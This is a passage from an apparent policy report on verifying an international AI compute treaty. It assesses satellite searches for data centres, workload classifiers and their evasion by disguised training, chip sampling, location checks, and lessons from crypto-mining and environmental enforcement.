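Classifiers can also miss types of facility they weren't trained on. The refinery classifier found only 292 of the 1,222 listed petroleum terminals, or 24%. It had not been trained on terminals and probably found some because they, like refineries, have storage tanks. A classifier trained on large commercial data centres may do similarly badly on AI chips in a building of another design, although the size of the drop can't be predicted from this result. An undeclared site has no particular reason to look like the sites that companies advertise.

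Image quality varies by country as well. Sheng and colleagues used aerial photographs taken on days with little cloud, scaled to 2.5 metres per pixel. They note that such pictures are not publicly available for most of the world, and propose trying satellite images with 10-metre pixels. A 2,000-square-metre computing hall covers about 320 pixels at the finer scale but only 20 at the coarser one, probably too few to make out its cooling equipment. A government with its own satellites would have much better pictures, but it would still need known sites in the right countries to train a classifier.

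Testers can measure how well a classifier works in an unfamiliar country by keeping every site in that country out of the training images and then running the classifier there. The resulting score would be far more informative for a treaty than one from a random selection of familiar sites. Countries with few known data centres are the hardest to test, and a classifier would be least reliable there.

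### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Concealment lowers the detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten are very uncertain by how much, but they think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide.

Nuclear monitoring has the same problem. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that the visible signs of weapons work are subtle, differ from one facility to another and are often deliberately hidden. It concludes that no automatic method can judge from images whether a site is making weapons. In the institute's experiment, experienced analysts and student researchers looked for clues by comparing thermal images with ordinary photographs and open-source evidence. Software can help people like these decide where to look. Epoch AI also combines satellite images with permits, and its staff vet every entry in its catalogue of large AI data centres.

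*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses in detail whether outsiders could detect a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It assumes the cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including all the networking equipment. Nobody has built anything close to that size underwater. Microsoft's best-known underwater module, which operated off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. The assessment therefore relies on order-of-magnitude calculations, not field tests.

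All that power ends up as heat in the water. The estimated warming is the heat divided by the amount of water that flows past each second and by water's capacity to absorb heat. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would warm the water by about 0.7 °C if the heat spread through a depth of 35 metres, and by about 2.4 °C if it stayed in the top 10 metres. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by around 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins, so a satellite might detect such a site in calm or very shallow water. Along most open coasts, currents would dilute the heat until the warming was indistinguishable from natural variation.

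Researchers have used satellites to track warm water from a nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases its warm water at the surface, in one place. Thermal images from Landsat 8, a US government satellite, have pixels 100 metres wide, so an underwater cluster of 1.7 to 9 hectares would cover only about two to nine pixels, and cloud would often hide them. A newer commercial satellite produces much sharper thermal images, but according to Teague and colleagues, it lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to correct for moisture in the air and measure the sea's actual temperature.

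Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply (100 or 120 hertz), and the hum carries through water. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could pick it up from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. The estimate is rough because they put the uncertainty in the loudness of the source at about 15 decibels either way, which changes the distance in their formula by a factor of ten. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside them, whether or not the state gave permission.

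A sensor that picked up the hum could easily raise a false alarm, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all produce sound in the same narrow band. An analyst could look at the overtones, check that the source stays put and compare its position with declared installations, but none of these checks would be conclusive with a single listening sensor. To confirm that the source is a data centre, somebody would probably have to send an underwater vehicle to map the seabed with sonar, which Teague and colleagues think a treaty would need to authorise explicitly.

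Satellite cameras and radar can't detect a working site 30 metres underwater, but they are much better at detecting one under construction. Construction requires large pressure vessels, which at most a few dozen shipyards can make, and heavy power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Monitors can photograph the yards and follow the ships. This works only if they are already watching, so they would miss a site that a state finished before the agreement took effect. They would also miss a site whose cable-laying looked like ordinary commercial work.

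Repairs might reveal a finished underwater site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues infer that a large underwater training run would need regular visits by ship, which satellites could detect. Not every interruption would require a visit, because some faults can be fixed remotely, and a rich state could install spare equipment and leave broken machines where they are. Still, Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the main obstacle to training a model underwater, and expect that hiding computing power would be much easier on land.

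## Tests of software that infers what known chips are doing

An owner can break an agreement at a site it has declared. It could report 10,000 chips, say they are used only to answer users' questions, and train a new model on some of them. The site would look the same from above, so inspectors would have to infer the chips' use from their behaviour, which is what workload classifiers are meant to do.

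This software mostly has to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. In inference, data pass forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update that applies those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. This gives a chip's power draw and memory use a repeating pattern that the software can look for.

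### From measurements to a flag

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine ordinary management counters on Nvidia chips. Once a second, a monitoring program reads the counters, which include power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. The counters reveal nothing about the content of the model or its data.

The software cuts the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. To teach the classifier which features indicate training, Rahman and Tajdari ran known jobs, labelled the windows, and fitted a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on each window. The forest estimates the probability that the chip is training a model, and whoever runs the monitor sets the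 alarm threshold. If the owner has declared only inference, an alarm is a reason to investigate possible undeclared training.

The test covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari left each chip model in turn out of the classifier's training examples and then tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99% for all nine.

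Suppose a declared inference site runs 10,000 jobs a day and the monitor judges each job once, from a single window.

| Hidden training jobs among the 10,000 | Found, at 98.9% detection | Found, at 42.6% detection | Innocent jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 306 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 306 |
| 100 | 99 | 43 | 303 |

The 42.6% detection rate is for the hardest disguise in the study. With ten undisguised training jobs, only about 3% of flags would be correct. In the test, 97.4% were correct because a little over half of the test windows were training, and the share of correct flags falls as training becomes rarer.

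The number of false flags could be much higher, because the 3.06% apparently applies to 30-second windows and most jobs last longer than that. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. If the errors were independent, 98% of innocent hour-long jobs would trigger at least one flag. The errors are probably not independent, since an unusual job is likely to confuse the classifier repeatedly and an ordinary one not at all. Converting the rate per window into a rate per job requires knowing how the errors cluster, and the monitor needs a rule for combining results across windows before it accuses anyone.

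### When the operator tries to mislead the monitor

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether an operator could evade the classifier by disguising its jobs. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier as they went. A classifier trained only on undisguised jobs detected none of the AI training under one disguise and 6% under another. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every case.

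A real violator may try something new, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the training examples and then measures detection on that family. Detection averaged 92.2%, but it was below 90% for five of the 20 families and only 42.6% for the hardest. In that hardest case, the operator had studied the classifier's internal workings, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as a disaster for the regulator. It might be normal under a treaty, because a state would probably want to examine the monitoring software before letting it run on its chips.

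Reading the nine counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, which is a large part of this method's appeal. Rahman and Tajdari contrast it with WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, which takes more detailed readings through a debugging tool. By their account, WAVE adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. They put WAVE's accuracy at 87% to 93%, but that figure is for distinguishing kinds of inference from one another, so it isn't comparable with their own 98.2% for telling training from everything else. A tool that slows jobs this much could only be used for spot checks.

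A serious weakness of the low-overhead counters is that the owner's software reads them out and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. Those measurements indicate whether a chip is busy, but an inspector needs to know more than that.

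### Sensors that the owner does not control

Inspectors could instead bring their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

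Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, each time leaving the tested disguise out of the classifier's examples. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but they wrote that rule to deal with that disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence about how the tool would do against a new one. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% cut, a run that should take a month would take more than three.

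A probe on every chip would require physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the use of a single power meter for a whole facility. During a large training run, the chips repeatedly calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their software searches for this cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

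A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by adding up the evidence over a day. Their monitor then raised three false alarms in 2,000 innocent days and still caught 87% of training runs under the best disguise they found, which nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model. The team simulated all of these days and had no measurements from a real facility to check their model of inference against.

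Network data have had less of this kind of testing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the traffic typical of training stays on a site's internal network, where a sensor on the site's outside connections can't detect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on those outside connections that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre, but it is aimed at inference for customers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server distinguishes training from inference, since both spread work across several chips. They also warn that the number of chips on a job is an unreliable indicator, because a state can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

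Rahman and Tajdari's results are more encouraging. They detected at least 99.6% of training under four disguises that used several chips at once, which they attribute to the pattern of traffic between the chips. This explanation still needs to be tested, because none of their nine counters measures the chips' dedicated links directly. They also tested no machine with more than eight chips.

### Flagging anything that differs from the declaration

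All these classifiers look for training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a model only to recordings of the current that one H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. With this approach, inspectors don't need to guess which disguises an operator might use.

The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, although in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But one alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The half-hour of declared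 inference produced no alarms, but the true rate during inference could still be as high as six false alarms an hour. Kimpson used a single small model, and none of his disguises was adapted to this detector.

The method depends on the reference recordings, and mistakes in them can go unnoticed. In one trial, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included an idle chip, but those used to fit the model did not. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so its output looked the same as that of a working monitor at a site with no violations. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts. The test job must closely resemble work a violator might hide, because a monitor that flags an obvious job can still miss a subtle one.

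The monitor's alarms also give less information than a classifier's flags. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct, since the work was undeclared, but an owner who forgot to declare a physics simulation would look the same as one secretly training a model.

### Why some innocent work looks like training

Large-batch inference is hard to distinguish from training because it keeps a chip's arithmetic units just as busy. So does processing a long prompt before the model writes an answer. Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic done per byte of data moved in 286 non-training set-ups on one H100 model, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range for training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so that share is not an estimate for ordinary sites, but the overlap does rule out a simple test based on how hard a chip is working.

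Kimpson got worse results when he ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings. The one they had strengthened against disguises flagged as training every window of declared prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. An inspector could not have known in advance from either classifier which error to expect.

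A scientific simulation may repeat the same calculation at every time step, which can produce a steady cycle like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such loops can set off their facility meter, as can bulk inference run in regular batches. A chip's power management adds another rhythm. Inspectors could list the known rhythms at each site that don't come from training, but an operator who saw the list could make training look like one of them.

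Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is a hard case. The agreement may allow it below a certain size, so detecting it correctly does not always mean finding a violation. Some fine-tuning also changes only a small part of the model, which leaves a fainter trace that the software is more likely to miss.

Inspectors need to know how much computation took place to tell a small permitted run from a large forbidden one. Power readings are a poor guide to this because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated an upper limit on the work that could be hidden from a power meter on an Nvidia A100, even if inspectors had confirmed the number format of the declared work. The limit was 116% of the chip's full capacity in that format.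 It can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. This worst case may not be achievable, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

### Sampling chips

Inspectors need a second kind of check to settle whether a flagged job was forbidden, because better statistics alone won't do it. Shavit (2023) proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to match each saved copy to a recorded run.

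If 5% of a site's chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, inspectors who check 60 randomly chosen chips have a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of missing it, and so about a 95% chance of finding it. The number of chips they need to check depends much more on the share with evidence than on the size of the site, so 60 is enough whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. For the same chance of success, they would need about 300 chips if the share were 1%, and about 3,000 if it were 0.1%. If only half the chips in a forbidden run had saved a usable copy, the share would drop from 5% to 2.5%, and inspectors checking 60 chips would find evidence only 78% of the time.

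Flags can reduce the number of jobs inspectors need to check. In the earlier example, ten of the site's 10,000 jobs were hidden training. Inspectors who sampled from all the jobs at random would need to check about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they sampled only from the 316 flagged jobs, they would need to check about 80, even though 97% of the flags are wrong. Inspectors should still check some unflagged jobs at random, because the classifier would miss six of the ten under the hardest disguise.

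Shavit's design needs chips that can save and protect these copies. He noted in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some could not be upgraded.

### Re-running recorded work

A saved copy of a model becomes strong evidence when someone can reproduce it. In Shavit's scheme, the owner and the inspectors check together whether retraining from the owner's record would produce the same copy. If it would, they know which training run the chip took part in and can compare that run with the rules. If no record leads to the copy, the owner has a model on its chips that its records don't explain.

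Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends this idea to inference and to existing chips. Devices on the network cables record the work that goes in and out. The data stay with the owner, and the inspectors receive only a signed hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. The inspectors then choose records at random, and a sealed computer on the site re-runs the work and reports whether the results agree with the record.

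A classifier flags measurements that appear to resemble training, and the accused state can dispute the software or its examples. In a re-run, both sides can repeat the calculation from the same fixed record, but they can still disagree about why the results differ. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, or from evaluation software that gives a wrong result in an unusual case. He expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so one innocent mismatch per million would produce several every day. He argues that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, and that cheating would be easy to excuse if they dismissed them all. Before they start, both sides would therefore need to test the system for typical innocent faults and agree on the steps for investigating mismatches further.

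Re-running can only confirm work that somebody recorded. To show that a chip did nothing else, inspectors must also account for its remaining capacity. According to Kimpson and colleagues, re-running the declared work on the inspectors' own chips could lower the upper limit on how much hidden work the chip could have done from 116% of capacity to 34%. But this requires knowing the clock speed at which the owner's chip ran, which inspectors have no deployable way to observe. Without it, the limit stays at about 100%. With the clock speed known, further assumptions, such as that the hidden work resembles one of two set-ups the team had measured, would lower the limit to 5.9%. A trusted on-site reading of the power the chip uses for anything other than computing would lower it to about 3%.

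### Checking where a chip is

These checks fail if the chip has left the site, so some proposals would have each chip regularly prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away.

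A prompt reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied its key. A slow reply may mean the chip has moved, but a busy network or an indirect cable route can cause the same delay, so it is only a reason to try again from another server. Rahman and Tajdari say research on the feasibility of locating chips is still under way, and they point out that a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is doing.

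Chips often fail to reply for innocent reasons. A chip may have broken, or technicians may have switched it off for repairs, changed a firewall or disconnected the whole cluster for security. If one chip in a thousand were out of service on a given day, a site with 100,000 chips would have 100 silent ones. Such outages often affect a whole rack or building at once, appear in the maintenance log and end within days. If a chip has broken for good, the owner can usually show it to an inspector, who can read its serial number, but the owner can't do this if the chip has been moved elsewhere.

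Inspectors could avoid most false alarms by flagging a chip only after it had been silent for 30 days. But a thousand diverted H100s could finish a banned training run in about that time, so the waiting period would have to be shorter, and inspectors would make more visits to look at broken hardware.

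## What monitoring in actual use has found and missed

Epoch AI, which also traces chip ownership, runs a public catalogue of large AI data centres, the closest existing equivalent of the search a treaty would require. Epoch AI says the catalogue covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The average site is therefore about 157 megawatts, far above the 10-megawatt level below which satellite search becomes unreliable.

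Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most candidate sites come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and that staff usually turn to satellite images afterwards. For example, staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found a few sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, for example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same area.

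A state that hides a site won't announce it, so the catalogue is better evidence about measuring known sites than about finding unknown ones. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy research group, warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find from images alone, and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. The Madison County search suggests that knowing only the county can be enough to find a site, at least when the owner hasn't tried to disguise the buildings.

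### From fans to megawatts

Once they have an address, Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The analysts then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each one from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using a model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The power of the computing equipment follows from a simple formula:

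computing power draw = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating the capacity from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

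Few of the estimates have had such a direct check. Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was nearly perfect in both. Where it had another figure to compare against, such as a chip count, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model using the same figures, so this range is not an independent test. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a treaty banned sites above 10 megawatts and the model estimated that a building used 12, the true figure would probably be between about 8.6 and 17 megawatts, so the building could easily be legal.

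Larger errors are possible if the analysts misidentify the equipment. When they first examined Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power. A mistake that produced a believable estimate would be harder to catch. Analysts could also underestimate Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious external cooling but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

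Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 818,000 H100s. It estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has only 946 megawatts but the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, because its chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from who owns a site and when it opened, and inspectors may know neither about an undeclared site.

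Comparing several sources can narrow the uncertainty. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of the power of each building, some from direct reports and others from their own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. Analysts would have fewer sources to compare for an undeclared site.

### Why 46% coverage is not a 54% miss rate

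In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

The other 54% is not the method's miss rate, because Epoch AI has not examined most places in the world. It looks mainly for the largest sites and has not tried to add many smaller data centres. It also concentrates on the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out facilities that opened before 2024.

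The percentage also measures computing power, so a one-gigawatt site can count as much as a hundred ten-megawatt sites. Coverage can rise because the staff spend more time searching or because a few very large data centres open, even if the staff get no better at recognising data centres in photographs.

Measuring a miss rate would require a different test, such as giving analysts only satellite images of a region where the electricity company has listed every data centre, then counting how many they find. Until someone runs such a test, the catalogue's miss rate could be higher or lower than 54%. The coverage figure is still useful for planning a treaty because it indicates how much computing power inspectors could not yet match to a building in the catalogue.

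### When images and announcements disagree

Analysts can also use satellite images to check an owner's claims about a known site, and FAS did this at two sites. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before showed disturbed earth, which is consistent with that claim. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was still nearing completion in late August. FAS concludes that the announcement was premature, but says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

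FAS reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, but that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. FAS calls this a clear violation, based on its own reading of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI had approval for by then.

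The Memphis photographs were strong evidence because anyone could count the turbines and compare the total with a number in a permit. Treaty inspectors could seldom count chips this way, because chips are indoors. The Ajman case shows why false statements shouldn't all be treated as cheating, since the most likely explanation there is optimistic publicity. FAS chose two well-documented sites, so these cases can't show how often announcements are wrong. The study's author had also helped annotate images for Epoch AI, so the study isn't fully independent of the catalogue.

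### An untraced chip is not a hidden chip

Chip records may help find what the catalogue leaves out. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 1.12 million of these chips are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Most of these chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts customers in its "Other" category if they are not among the biggest cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese buyers, so the category would include a small cloud company that openly rents out its chips. Some chips may not be in a data centre yet, because chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers for someone else.

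Inspectors could also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a traced chip is in a declared site. The records show who owns a chip, but not where it is or how it is being used, so a well-known company could keep chips it bought openly in a building it never reported. The records are weakest on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but this excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which are presumably counted under other owners.

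If an inspectorate flagged every untraced chip, it would have 4.5 million flags and would not know how many were correct. A missing owner is much stronger evidence when combined with a second fact about the same chips, such as a delivery address at a company with no declared data centre.

### A cannabis farm that turned out to be a bitcoin mine

Police and electricity companies already search for buildings by their heat and power use. In May 2021, police in Sandwell, England, raided an industrial unit expecting to find cannabis plants, but found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The BBC's *Sandwell Bitcoin mine found stealing electricity* reports that they had received a tip-off about people visiting throughout the day, and that a police drone had detected a lot of heat from the building. The Independent's *Cryptocurrency ‘mine’ found stealing electricity in West Midlands* adds that wiring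 and ventilation ducts were visible.

The drone had measured the heat correctly, and the wiring and ducts were real. But all three came from heavy electricity use, so together they were little better than one piece of evidence, and none of them showed whether the electricity was powering lamps or computers. The police also had reason to expect cannabis, because cryptocurrency mines were rare. The sergeant in charge believed this was only the second one the force had found.

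The police did find an offence, an illegal connection to the electricity supply. But the sergeant said that, as she understood it, mining cryptocurrency was not itself illegal. If the operators had paid for their power, the police would have raided a lawful business. An undeclared AI site would be at least as hard to distinguish from an ordinary data centre by its heat.

### Illegal mines in Malaysia and Thailand

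Malaysia has searched for hidden computers on a much larger scale. Cryptocurrency mining is legal there if operators register and follow other rules, but many miners steal their electricity. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes police flying drones over shops and empty houses to look for unexpected heat, while officers on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents have also helped by complaining of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines.

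The national electricity company also keeps a database of owners and tenants of suspected premises and is installing smart meters that report tampering, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025).

Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reports that Malaysian authorities found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025. The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power ministry* gives the same number but calls the premises "suspected" mines. These reports don't show how accurate the search was, because it is unclear whether the premises were confirmed as illegal mines or only flagged, in which case some may not be illegal mines.

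Police figures don't give the precision. A deputy minister told parliament that 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 had led to 629 arrests and the seizure of 75,578 machines, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid, but the average doesn't show how many raids found nothing. Dividing the raids by the 13,827 premises would not give the precision either, because the two totals cover different years and the electricity company may have dealt with many premises without a police raid.

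In July 2026, Thai officers seized about 1,900 mining machines after engineers at the provincial electricity company noticed unusual power use at several warehouses near Bangkok. Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026) reports that the operators had tapped a high-voltage line ahead of the meters and had probably been running for more than a year. Detection that took this long would come far too late to stop a training run that lasts a month.

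Earlier that month, police found a bitcoin mine of only 18 machines in an apparently abandoned building, where its operators had allegedly stolen power for over two years. Thai Examiner's *Bitcoin mining soundproofed room found in Pathum Thani derelict building by police* (2026) describes soundproofed walls, hidden wiring and a monthly electricity bill of 35.62 baht, or about one US dollar. Software that searched billing records for a high, steady load would have ranked this building among the least suspicious in the area.

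The people who run the monitoring can also defeat it. In another Thai case, investigators seized 3,642 machines and accused three officials of the provincial electricity company and a retired colleague of helping the miners. According to The Thaiger's *DSI uncovers 4 PEA officials linked to illegal crypto mining*, the alleged help included supplying electricity and transformers and watching power loads so the mine would avoid detection. The officials reportedly received between 100,000 and more than 400,000 baht a month. Under a treaty, the risk would be greater if the inspected state owned the electricity company, because the state could order staff to falsify records without bribing them.

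These cases apply only partly to AI sites, because most of the mine operators were stealing electricity. Theft leaves a gap between the power a utility supplies and the power it bills for, and engineers can look for that gap without knowing what is inside the building. An undeclared AI site that paid its bills would leave no such gap, so inspectors could look only at the size and steadiness of its load.

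### Farms, wetlands and oil spills

Environmental agencies face a problem closer to that of treaty monitors, since they look for facilities that lack a permit. A well-studied example in the United States is the large livestock farm, which confines many animals in a small area and can pollute nearby water. The Environmental Protection Agency has struggled for decades to locate these farms. *Deep Learning with Satellite Imagery to Enhance Environmental Enforcement* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu, 2020) proposes that image classifiers could do much of the searching.

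They also describe monitoring that agencies already use. In Massachusetts, officials compared images by eye with permit records and found 3,000 places where someone had filled in wetland without permission. A treaty inspectorate would likewise have to find each site and then check it against a list of what the owner has declared. In Canada, software flags possible oil spills in satellite images and alerts surveillance aircraft in real time. The crews check whether the oil is there, and courts have accepted the resulting evidence. Under a treaty, though, a state suspected of hiding a data centre might refuse to let such aircraft in.

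Brazil's space research institute runs several satellite systems that give early warning of deforestation in the Amazon, including experimental ones that use images only five days apart. Australia has used aerial photographs in court to prove illegal land clearing. These examples show that images can lead to enforcement. But Handan-Nader and colleagues, who describe them, don't report how many alerts were false, so the examples can't show how reliable the alerts are.

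A newer dataset of livestock farms, *CAFOSat* (Hoque, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), includes a more careful check. The researchers started from existing lists of farms, many with inaccurate locations. They ran a classifier on aerial images of the listed pig and poultry farms, then looked at all 3,286 images that it labelled as farms with at least 80% confidence. That figure includes any images they rejected, so it doesn't give the classifier's precision. Most of its detections should be correct anyway, because the images came from places already listed as farms.

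### Checking the places that raised no flag

Hoque and colleagues also checked images that the classifier had rejected, which few monitoring programmes do. They examined all 2,344 rejections and a random 2,169 of the other images by hand, 4,513 in total. Their breakdown of the hand-checked set lists 4,467 images, of which 1,570 show no farm. The totals suggest that this is the same set without a few rare types of livestock. If so, at most about 1,600 of the rejections were correct, and the classifier wrongly rejected more than 700 farms, or nearly a third of the 2,344. Some of these errors may have occurred because it was trained on pig and poultry farms in North Carolina.

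This is the share of rejected images that did contain a farm. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of farms that the classifier rejected. The share of wrong rejections would be much smaller in a search of ordinary countryside, where nearly every rejected image would have no farm in it.

Official lists often omit small farms and farms without permits, which can also cause errors in training data. Hoque and colleagues took their farm-free training images from places well away from any listed farm, but those images could still have included unlisted farms. A classifier trained on images of such farms labelled as empty land would learn to reject the kind of site that regulators most want to find. The same could happen if the "ordinary buildings" used to train a data-centre classifier included an undeclared site.

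Air-quality monitoring provides a rare estimate of how often a system that regulators use misses violations. Only 21% of US counties have sensors for fine particles. Handan-Nader and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sullivan and Krupnick, who used satellite data, which also covered places without sensors, to check how well the sensors identified areas with illegal levels of pollution. They estimated that 24 million people lived in counties that regulators had misclassified by relying on the sensors, and that the false-negative rate was above 50%. Satellite estimates also have errors.

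Checking a random sample of unflagged places is simpler in principle, but the sample must be very large when violations are rare. Suppose an electricity company's software flags 1,000 of a million premises, and inspectors confirm illegal mines at 600 of them. They then search 1,000 unflagged premises at random and find no mines. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the unflagged premises, or about 3,000, could still contain a mine. The software's detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 100%. To show that the software had missed no more than 60 mines, the inspectors would have to search about 50,000 unflagged premises and find no mines.

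They could find missed mines sooner by searching the premises that the software came closest to flagging. But this would not reveal mines that the software cannot distinguish from ordinary premises.

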